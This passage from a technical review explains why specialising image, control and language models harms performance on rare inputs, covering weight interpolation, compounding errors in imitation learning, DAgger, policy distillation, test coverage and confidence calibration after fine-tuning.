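Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, showed how well this could work for image classifiers using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. On six shifts in the data, such as satellite pictures from other regions, an equal mixture (p = 0.5) was 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model. It lost at most 0.3 points on the kind of data used for fine-tuning.

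This is surprising because averaging two separately trained networks usually produces a network no better than one with random weights. But a fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained one, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They recommend mixing the two equally when a developer has no other information.

Others have since found similar gains. In Minderer and colleagues' experiments, mixing gave a better trade-off than fine-tuning alone at every ratio they tried, and beat training on the old and new data together. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied an equal mixture to a model fine-tuned to recognise birds. Mixing raised one score on held-out data from 71.6 to 82.3, and the corresponding score on the fine-tuning task from 91.1 to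 91.5. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the method to combine the varied answers a language model gives early in fine-tuning with its later accuracy.

Bui and colleagues found that their detectors needed a smaller pretrained share. With a share of p = 0.25, proposal coverage rose for all three detectors in both the tabletop and car domains. In-domain average precision fell by less than one point in four of the six cases and by at most 2.47 points. An equal mixture would have been a poor choice for YOLOX in the tabletop domain, where in-domain average precision dropped from 79.98 at p = 0.25 to 66.61 at p = 0.5 and 24.18 at p = 0.75.

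The output layers may explain why these detectors tolerated less mixing than CLIP. A new output layer has no pretrained version to mix with, so it stays fully fine-tuned while mixing moves the features beneath it back toward their pretrained state. The output layer then no longer matches the features it receives, as also happens with feature distortion.

A developer can choose p by deciding how much in-domain accuracy to give up, which requires no examples of the objects at risk. The researchers chose p from five of their six cases and tested it on the sixth. With an allowed average loss of one point, p was about 0.25 every time. A limit of a quarter of a point gave about 0.15 on average, and a limit of five points gave about 0.36. But a developer still needs photographs of other objects to find out how much proposal coverage the mixture has restored.

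### The part played by normalisation statistics

The repair mixes more than the trained weights. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal by averages that the network stored during training:

normalised signal = (signal − stored mean) / stored standard deviation

Fine-tuning replaces the stored mean and standard deviation used for normalisation with values that suit the narrow domain. In an illustrative case, an ordinary photograph produces a signal of 5, which a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 normalise to 3. If fine-tuning changes the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 2, the same signal is normalised to 0.5, and later layers may hardly respond. A detector can therefore respond differently to a photograph even where its trained weights have not changed.

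Bui and colleagues separated the effects of the repair's two parts in YOLOX. Mixing only the trained weights raised proposal coverage at IoU 0.5 by 2.74 points in one domain and 6.28 in the other. Mixing the stored statistics as well added further coverage, which made up over half of the full repair's gain in the tabletop domain and about a third in the car domain.

Researchers who adapt models to new domains usually recommend the opposite, recalculating the statistics on images from the new domain. Doing so gave about the same in-domain accuracy as the study's own repair, but proposal coverage at IoU 0.5 was 2.2 to 3.5 points lower. Restoring the pretrained statistics completely lowered in-domain average precision by 14.5 points. These results come from one detector, and the repair does not apply to networks whose normalisation stores no such statistics.

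A penalty during training for moving away from the pretrained weights did better than interpolation in 22 of 24 comparisons on Faster R-CNN, but worse in all 24 on YOLOX. A developer who still has some pretraining data can do better by including it in fine-tuning and then mixing the weights. For detectors that match images with words, another option is to leave the network unchanged and learn only a new word. *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting* (2025) did this with three photographs of a real corgi. When prompted for a stuffed toy corgi in a picture that also contained a real one, the adapted detector picked out the toy, while the original detector and one adapted by another method could not tell the two apart. That is a single example, but it shows a detector combining a newly learned word with knowledge from its pretraining.

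## Controllers that reach states they were not trained on

A controller's mistakes can raise r, its share of rare inputs, because its actions affect its next input. If a narrowed steering policy turns slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from further left than in the images it trained on, and the policy may steer even worse from there. By contrast, when an object detector misses a mug, the mistake has no effect on the next photograph it receives.

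Many controllers learn by imitating an expert, a method called behaviour cloning. A developer records the expert, which may be a person, a planning program or a larger model, and trains a policy to repeat the expert's action in each recorded state (the situation at one step of the task). This resembles distillation on states that the teacher visited, except that the student may see only the teacher's chosen actions. The held-out test data usually come from the expert's runs too, so in-domain accuracy measures the policy only in states like those the expert reaches.

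### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a cloned policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert in a share e of the states the expert visits. The bound follows in four steps:

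1. Until its first disagreement, the policy does what the expert would have done, at the same cost.
2. The chances of disagreement at the individual steps average e, so they add up to T × e. The chance that the policy has gone wrong by any given step is therefore at most T × e.
3. Once the policy has gone wrong, each step can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert.
4. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most T × e to the expected cost, which gives:

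extra cost ≤ e × T²

Take T = 100 and e = 0.001. The policy makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average, and if each is harmless, that is the end of the matter. Now suppose that the first mistake ruins every step from then on. If all the risk falls on the first step, the policy has a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, an expected loss of 10, which is exactly the bound. If the risk is the same at every step, the loss is about half that. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write it as a sum, in which each term is the chance that the first mistake comes at a given step, multiplied by the number of steps it ruins:

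lost steps = e × T + e(1 − e) × (T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(T − 1) × 1

This comes to 4.9 for 100 steps. The table gives the same calculation for longer tasks, with a middle case in which each mistake loses five steps.

| Steps (e = 0.001) | Expected mistakes, if harmless | Steps lost if each mistake costs five | Steps lost if the first mistake ruins the rest | Bound, e × T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
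| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 | 1,000 |

Every entry describes a policy that is right in 99.9% of the expert's states, so a developer cannot tell from in-domain accuracy alone whether a 1,000-step job will lose five steps or more than a third of them.

### When errors do not compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a condition under which the loss grows only in proportion to T:

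extra cost ≤ u × T × e′

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small however long the task is. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

The other quantity, e′, is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, whereas e is its error rate in the expert's states. Recovery therefore has to be possible, and the policy also has to be able to recover. Behaviour cloning may never teach it to, because a good expert seldom needs to recover.

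Ross and colleagues saw this in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly, and it always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. Jumping would have freed it, but the training data contained no examples of the expert in that position. Recording more of the expert's play did not improve the results.

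Errors also compound less when earlier outputs make up only a small part of the next input. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue. It read 82% of letters correctly without the clue. With the clue, it read 83.6% correctly when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained on its own guesses. A wrong guess did little harm because the program still had the image of the next letter.

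### DAgger

The method that produced the 85.5% is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced to bring e′ down. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included. Optionally, the expert chooses some of the actions.
3. The expert labels every state in those runs with the action it would have taken there.
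4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert labels the states that the policy reaches. With each round, the data include more of the states that this particular policy tends to reach.

In a racing game on a track with no barriers, a human expert supplied the steering, and each lap gave about 1,000 training examples. Training the cloned policy on more of the expert's laps did not make the car fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chose at random among policies from different rounds, the car still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and did not fall off at all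 after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved with each round. Ross and colleagues plausibly suggest that this small difference arose because early policies got stuck and produced thousands of nearly identical examples, while an expert that occasionally took over freed Mario to reach new places.

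DAgger's theoretical guarantee requires roughly as many rounds as the task has steps. One of its policies then has an error rate, on the states it reaches itself, close to that of the best single policy for all the states collected. If the student is small, even the best policy may not be very good. A student that must handle the middle of the track and every way of leaving it has more to learn than one that handles only the middle, so a small student may make more errors on common states as it learns to recover from rare ones. The racing policy was only a weighted sum of pixel values, which suggests that even a simple student can learn to recover with few extra errors on common states, at least on one track.

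### Tasks with no way back

DAgger cannot help if the first mistake is final. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learning method there is some task on which its expected loss is at least of the order of

S × T² / N

up to a maximum of about T, where S is the number of possible states and N the number of expert runs. In the task they construct, the expert's action leads to a fresh state drawn from a fixed distribution. Any other action leads to a dead end that earns nothing for the rest of the run. All but two of the states are rare, each with a chance of 1/(N + 1) of appearing at a given step, and the right action may differ from step to step. At any step, about 37% of the rare states will therefore not have appeared in any of the N runs, and the learner can only guess what the expert would do.

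The result holds even if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs, as DAgger does. A learner that departs from the expert's advice lands in the dead end and sees nothing new, so it learns most by following the expert throughout. When the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, plain cloning already achieves a loss of this order, so DAgger cannot beat it in the worst case.

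This result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's. Their example showed that a policy with error rate e can lose as much as the bound allows, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would learn that example perfectly from a single demonstration.

The two kinds of task need different data. In the racing game, the missing states were ones the expert never reached, so more expert laps did not help. The expert in Rajaraman and colleagues' task does reach the missing states, but rarely, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. Most real tasks probably involve both kinds of missing state. A robot arm can try again after a poor grasp but not after dropping a glass, and a car can correct a drift but not a collision. To prevent irreversible mistakes, the developer needs examples of the rare states that come before them, because data on recovery cannot help once the mistake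 has happened.

Knowing how actions change the state also helps. If the learner has an exact model of these changes, such as a perfect simulator, and the expert is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues' method reduces the T² in the bound to T^1.5. For a 100-step task, this makes that factor ten times smaller.

### Whose states to distil on

When the expert is a model, a developer can run it to label any state, and so can choose freely which states to use. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared three choices of states for distilling a trained teacher into a student, using 1,000 randomly generated mazes of 20 by 20 squares. The choices were the states the teacher visited (teacher-driven), the states the student visited (student-driven), and states drawn uniformly from the whole maze. The loss at each state was always the usual mismatch between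 the teacher's and student's probabilities, so only the choice of states differed.

On average, student-driven distillation recovered the teacher's full performance in a third of the training steps that teacher-driven distillation needed, and about a tenth of those that uniform sampling needed. It also matched the teacher better across the whole maze than teacher-driven distillation did. Uniform sampling eventually gave the best match across the maze, but it was very slow and is impractical in worlds with many more states.

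Teacher-driven distillation did better on only one measure, how closely the student matched the teacher on the teacher's own runs. That is the in-domain test for a cloned policy, so a developer who relied on it would pick the student that performs worse when it acts alone.

The advantage of student-driven distillation disappeared as the teacher's choices became more random. A teacher that nearly always takes the same route gives the student examples from only a small part of the maze, even if the teacher would act correctly elsewhere. A more random teacher visits many of the places where the student will end up.

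These students stored a separate answer for each square, so what they learned in one square did not carry over to others. A neural network may generalise to some unvisited states, which could narrow the gap. Czarnecki and colleagues left that question to future work.

They also found a mathematical flaw in the student-driven method. Each update changes the student, which changes the states that count towards the loss. The usual update rule does not account for this, so in general it does not follow the slope of any fixed loss. The method still converges for students like these, but it can oscillate forever if the student also learns from rewards. Adding a reward for reaching states where student and teacher agree removes the problem.

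Faithful copying also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. In another test, Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted the teacher's preferred action in a quarter of the states. Students that copied the teacher in every state levelled off at a score of 2 to 4, while those that copied it only where its expected reward was higher than their own reached about 7. Adding states to the distillation data is therefore useful only where the teacher's answers are worth copying.

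### Distilled policies that generalise better than their teacher

A distilled policy can do better than the original in situations that neither was trained on. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a fixed set of situations, then distilled its policy into several new networks with different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They tested this ensemble in similar but new situations.

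Their theory covers tasks in which the new situations are transformed versions of the training ones, such as rotations, and the right action is the same in both. With A, B and C standing for constants that depend on the task and the networks, the bound has the form:

shortfall from the best possible policy ≤ A × (κ × B + C / √ensemble size)

The term κ (kappa) measures the largest gap in the training data. For rotations, it is the largest distance from any new direction to its nearest training direction. A larger ensemble shrinks only the part of the bound that comes from the networks' random starting weights, so it cannot make up for missing data. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, smooth tasks and a teacher that is perfect in the training situations.

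Real networks followed the same pattern. In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target from a shoulder placed anywhere on a circle around it. The table shows results for single distilled policies trained with the shoulder in two, four or eight evenly spaced positions. The angles determine the values of κ.

| Training positions | κ | Score in training positions | Score in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
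| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Scores in new positions nearly tripled, while training scores stayed practically the same. With four training positions, averaging 10 policies raised the score in new positions from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98. Doubling the number of training positions raised the score more than averaging 100 policies did.

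Extra data can help even when it comes from the same training situations. Weltevrede and colleagues tested a harder version of the task, in which the arm's starting pose also varied. They kept the same four training situations but recorded the teacher starting from additional poses. Poses chosen to complete the pattern of rotations raised the test score from 0.39 to 0.48, and random poses raised it to 0.49, so a developer can get this benefit without knowing which symmetry matters.

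The next experiment used Four Rooms, a maze game that does not fit the theory's assumptions. The original agent scored 0.92 in its training mazes and 0.74 in new ones. An ensemble of ten distilled policies did significantly better in new mazes, but required about 12% more steps of play than the agent's own training. The best data came from running an exploring policy first, then recording the teacher from wherever that policy ended up. Like DAgger, this method gives the student examples of how a competent policy acts from awkward positions.

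Another dataset mixed the teacher's runs with the explorer's. Students trained on it did well when they learned the teacher's probabilities for all the states, but badly when they copied the recorded actions, because half of those came from the explorer, which scores nothing. Unusual states are therefore worth including in the narrowing data only if they are labelled with the teacher's answers.

An ensemble of ten needs about ten times the computation of one member at every step, which could cancel the computation saved by using a smaller model. The results for single policies trained on more varied states are more relevant to most projects that specialise a model to its common inputs.

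### Language agents and a teacher that gets lost

All these methods assume that the teacher gives good answers in every state the student reaches. This assumption can fail in long tasks for language agents, because an agent's input includes everything it has done so far, and after several poor steps that history may look like nothing the teacher would have produced. *DASH-OPD* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why student-driven distillation, which it calls on-policy distillation, can achieve so little. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated laboratory tasks, on-policy distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate only from 16.21% to 16.36%.

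Their method passes control back and forth between student and teacher during training. After each turn by the student, the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to the student's action:

discrepancy = average over the action's tokens of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, that token contributes log 10, or 2.3. At each turn, the system subtracts the average discrepancy so far in the run from the current one and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. The teacher takes over when the total passes a threshold, or when the student repeats an action or receives the same observation for three turns in a row.

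While the teacher acts, the system makes the reverse comparison. It returns control to the student once the student's probabilities are close enough to the teacher's and the teacher has taken at least two turns. Because the totals build up over several turns, one odd action seldom causes a switch. The student trains on both its own turns and the teacher's.

Xia and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and tested the trained students without it. Besides ScienceWorld, they used WebShop (online shopping) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). The table gives success rates.

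| Model | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.00% | 40.88% | 23.01% |
| 4B student, before distillation | 9.00% | 33.94% | 16.21% |
| 4B student, student-driven | 12.00% | 36.50% | 16.36% |
| 4B student, DASH-OPD | 16.00% | 41.24% | 22.40% |
| 1.7B student, before distillation | 2.00% | 1.46% | 1.76% |
| 1.7B student, student-driven | 10.00% | 26.28% | 7.65% |
| 1.7B student, DASH-OPD | 13.00% | 32.85% | 12.77% |

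DASH-OPD also had higher success rates than four other distillation methods on every benchmark, at both sizes. But each figure comes from one training run. WebShop also has only 100 test tasks, so the 4-point gain there is a difference of four tasks. The gain on ScienceWorld, which has 1,308 tasks, is more convincing.

The researchers also recorded how long students continued after the teacher returned control during training. A student counts as lasting three turns if it completes them without another intervention or finishes the task successfully sooner. Each cell gives the 1.7B student's result first and the 4B student's second.

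| Benchmark | Average turns before control changed or the run ended | Lasted three turns | Lasted five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8.0 / 11.7 | 84% / 91% | 54% / 73% |
| ScienceWorld | 5.2 / 5.5 | 83% / 87% | 47% / 58% |
| WebShop | 3.2 / 3.9 | 43% / 53% | 31% / 41% |

Xia and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the teacher's help restores the student's ability to continue alone. The three-turn figures are weak evidence for this, because the total resets to zero at each handover and the rule against repetition cannot act until the student has taken three turns. Both make it easier for the student to last a few turns. The five-turn figures are more informative. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the smaller student needed help again within five turns in roughly half of the cases. Xia and colleagues also do not compare these students with ones that carried on without the teacher's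 help. Lasting longer shows only that the teacher did not assign the student's actions too low a probability, not that the student made progress on the task.

Removing parts of the method gives better evidence. On ALFWorld, the 4B student succeeded in 36.50% of tasks when the teacher never took over during training, 36.13% when the teacher took over but never handed back control, and 41.24% when control switched in both directions. The most useful data for specialising such an agent therefore seem to include its own mistakes, the teacher's recovery from them and the agent's next attempt, but exclude histories so unusual that the teacher's answers are no longer reliable.

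After deployment, the student runs without the teacher, so nothing computes the discrepancy that triggered help in training. Unless the developer adds a separate failure detector, an agent that drifts off course can keep issuing well-formed commands until the task ends.

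## Why the failures go unnoticed

Developers can miss a narrowed model's failures on rare inputs both in testing and in use. Random test sets contain few rare inputs. Once the model is in use, low confidence or words of doubt in its answers can point to failures, but narrowing can make both signs less reliable.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is of some rare kind, and a developer tests the model on 5,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary traffic. The chance that the test set contains no input of that kind is:

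(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

There is therefore a 61% chance that the test contains no example of the rare kind and gives no information about it. If one example does appear and the model gets it wrong, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because the accuracy of a model that is right 97% of the time typically varies by about 0.24 points between random test sets of this size. The developer would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one example, and a million to expect 100.

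A test without any failures still puts a limit on the overall failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n independent tests can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 3/n. For 5,000 tests, that limit is 0.06%, or six failures per 10,000 inputs. If the model always fails on a kind of input that occurs once in 10,000, this adds only one failure per 10,000, so a perfect score does not rule out the problem.

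The rule is more useful when a developer applies it to one kind of input at a time. If the model handles 300 examples of the rare kind without a failure, its error rate on that kind is probably below 1%. But the developer has to know that the kind exists, and would have to search about three million ordinary inputs to find 300 examples by chance.

The limit also holds only for the conditions that the developer sampled. Suppose that a camera system's test set contains only daytime pictures, and that 1% of the pictures in use come from night-time. The model could fail on every one of those, so the limit becomes:

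failure rate ≤ 99% × 3/n + 1% × 100%

If 1% of a model's inputs are night-time images and it passes 5,000 tests that all use daytime images, it could still fail on every night-time input. The rule of three (with no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n) limits only its daytime failure rate, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 1.06%. With 500,000 daytime tests, the bound is still 1.0006%. Adding 300 night-time tests without a failure to the original 5,000 would reduce it to roughly 0.07%.

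Real test sets often don't meet the rule's assumptions. Thousands of consecutive video frames may show the same few buses, so they count as far fewer independent tests. Nair and colleagues sampled their 1,000 test examples according to customers' habits. This gives a fair estimate of average performance, but a set of that size has a 37% chance of containing no example of an operation that customers need once in 1,000 requests. An in-domain test set of any size could not have revealed the losses of Bui and colleagues' detectors.

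### Confidence far from the training data

Once a model is in use, its developer usually doesn't have the correct answers and so cannot count its errors. The most obvious warning is then low confidence, which is also the simplest score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. But in a large family of networks, confidence can rise as inputs move further from the training data.

These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes almost certain of its answer in almost every direction, if the input moves far enough. The argument runs as follows:

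1. The units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. Multiply an input by a steadily growing factor, so that it moves along a straight line away from zero. Since the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. The score with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.
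4. The softmax function turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, because the scores of two such classes would differ by a constant there. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the scores. A gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. If the scores are proportional to the input, multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. This could happen if a sensor mistakenly started to report millimetres to a model trained on centimetres.

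Raising the softmax temperature does not solve the problem. At T = 4, the confidence for a gap of 5 falls to 78%, but another tenfold increase in the input brings it above 99.99%. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks do not have this problem, because their scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, and far from those examples the probabilities of all classes become almost equal.

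The theorem has limited relevance to photographs, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness and a picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to images. An unfamiliar photograph, such as one of a polar bear shown to a network trained on black bears, is well within the normal range of brightness, so the theorem does not predict how confident the network will be. The theorem also applies to general and narrowed networks alike, although a narrowed one is likely to receive more inputs unlike its training data.

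Hein and colleagues proposed training image classifiers to give all classes equal probability on random noise, and on versions of that noise altered to make the classifier as confident as possible. This also lowered confidence on real images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, later found a remedy that works at any distance. They add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose score depends on the squares of the network's features g₁, g₂ and so on:

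score of extra class = w₁·g₁² + w₂·g₂² + … + b, where every weight w is positive

The ordinary scores grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra class's score eventually overtakes them. Suppose a network has one feature, g. Its two ordinary classes score 2g and 1.5g, and the extra class scores 0.5g² − 3. At g = 1, the scores are 2, 1.5 and −2.5, and the top class keeps a confidence of about 62%. At g = 10, the scores are 20, 15 and 47, so the extra class gets almost all the probability.

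Rashid and colleagues prove that with this extra class, confidence in an ordinary class cannot approach 100% far from the training data. The proof does not cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, as most unfamiliar photographs are. To handle those, they train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, so its success probably depends on how well that collection matches the inputs the system receives in use.

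They also note that layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals within bounds, prevents the effect that Hein and colleagues described. Most language models use this or a similar normalisation, so their overconfidence must have other causes.

### Calibration after narrowing

The clearest evidence that specialisation itself distorts a model's confidence comes from CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. In prompt tuning, a developer replaces some words in that text with learned numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) tested seven tuning methods on 11 datasets. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new classes.

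*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) shows why a developer might miss such failures. Before tuning, CLIP was almost perfectly calibrated on pictures of different car models. After tuning on some of those car models with a standard method, CoOp, it remained well calibrated on them but became overconfident on the rest. A second method, KgCoOp, which limits how far tuning can move the prompt, preserved calibration on the rest but made CLIP underconfident on the car models used for tuning. A developer who checked calibration only on the car models used for tuning would have preferred CoOp and missed its overconfidence on the others.

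*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found both errors again and traced them to the gap between the top score and the others. Tuning shrinks this gap for classes in the tuning data and widens it for new classes.

The evidence on language models is less consistent. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and mathematics, using 12 ways to compute confidence. It tested whether good answers received higher confidence than bad ones, not whether answers given 90% confidence were right 90% of the time. After fine-tuning, this ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104.

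That even split is probably weak evidence about fine-tuning. One of the 12 measures is the average probability of the tokens in an answer, and another is their average entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. The results for these two are almost equal and opposite. For example, on one model's translations, the probability result improved by 0.209 and the entropy result worsened by 0.208. This would happen if high entropy had been counted as high confidence. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in mathematics.

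A better ranking does not prevent overconfidence. As fine-tuning continued, token probabilities rose on most answers, whether or not the answers improved. For example, with Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of the test questions, and confidence fell while quality rose for 12%. Confidence was also slightly higher on questions that resembled the training data. This could help flag unfamiliar inputs, but it makes confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer is correct.

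A language model can also state its confidence as a number when asked. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) evaluated these stated confidences with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points in one setting, while a method that adjusts the learning rate during training worsened it by 9.1 points. The Brier score also gets worse when accuracy falls, so these figures do not show how much of the change came from overconfidence.

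Broad training can damage calibration too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that teaches a model to follow requests. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. A developer who specialises an ordinary chat model may therefore start with an overconfident one.

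Fine-tuning can also improve calibration if it teaches the model to state its confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state how likely its answers were to be right. Its calibration improved on new questions from the training domains and on medical and legal questions, which were outside those domains.

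### Distilling certainty from a better-informed teacher

Distillation can train a student model to express unjustified confidence. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a correct solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that confidence near 100% is justified when the teacher's prompt contains the solution. A student trained to match every token of the teacher's output learns to state the same confidence, even though it must answer without the solution.

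The table gives their results for one self-distillation method on two models, before and after training. All figures are percentages, and the gap is the average stated confidence minus accuracy.

| Model and task | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7 → 97.2 | 31.0 → 49.1 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 67.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |
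| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1 → 88.2 | 33.8 → 45.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1 → 98.1 | 54.4 → 67.6 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Self-distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all four cases reported by Zhang and colleagues, because accuracy rose by more than confidence, although they write that it makes overconfidence worse. In some cases, however, confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B gave nearly every answer almost the same confidence. A correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of comparisons, down from 39.6%. For Olmo on the same task, this share rose from 35.1% to 50.3%.

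The Qwen3 model trained on tool use also answered chemistry questions, which were unfamiliar to it. It got 36.7% of them right, with an expected calibration error of 0.599. The original model's calibration error on the study's science questions was about the same, at 0.587, so self-distillation had left this severe miscalibration largely unchanged.

The remedy is to have the student answer each training question several times without help, then use the share of correct answers as the target for its stated confidence. Eight attempts per question were enough. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the gap changed from 32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose slightly. On the unfamiliar chemistry questions, the calibration error fell to 0.358, which is still large. The student's success rate on its training questions was evidently only a limited guide to how often it would succeed elsewhere.

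### Training away words of doubt

Language models trained for reasoning often interrupt their work with phrases such as "wait" or "maybe". A reader may take these as a warning, and they can lead the model to check a step. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that self-distillation can remove these phrases and make the model worse at unfamiliar problems (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, March 2026).

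They counted how often ten such words appeared in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to 100 difficult mathematics problems. The model used them an average of 182.5 times per answer without help, and 8.8 times when the prompt included a correct solution. The answers also shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, so the rate fell less steeply, from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on 800 correct answers that the model had written. It wrote one copy's answers without help and the other's with the solution in view. The table gives the percentage scores on four mathematics tests outside the training data.

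| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on answers written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Both training sets contained only correct answers, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the problem. When the model was given the solution, it had little need to explore or check its steps. The copy trained on those answers learned to work the same way on problems where it was not given the solution.

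But answers in the first set were about 12,000 tokens long and those in the second about 2,000, so the second copy may have done worse simply because it learned to stop too soon. To test the role of doubt more directly, the researchers trained the original model by reinforcement learning and penalised it for using any of the ten words, even in correct answers. Its scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt contributes to the loss, but the penalty also made the answers shorter, so the test does not fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

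*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by much the same team, tested adding doubt instead of removing it. The researchers took failed attempts by two models that seldom express doubt about their own work, cut each attempt off partway, inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, fewer attempts succeeded, and almost none did when the cut came 90% of the way through. The phrase did not point to any particular mistake, so it apparently helped by prompting the model to check for one.

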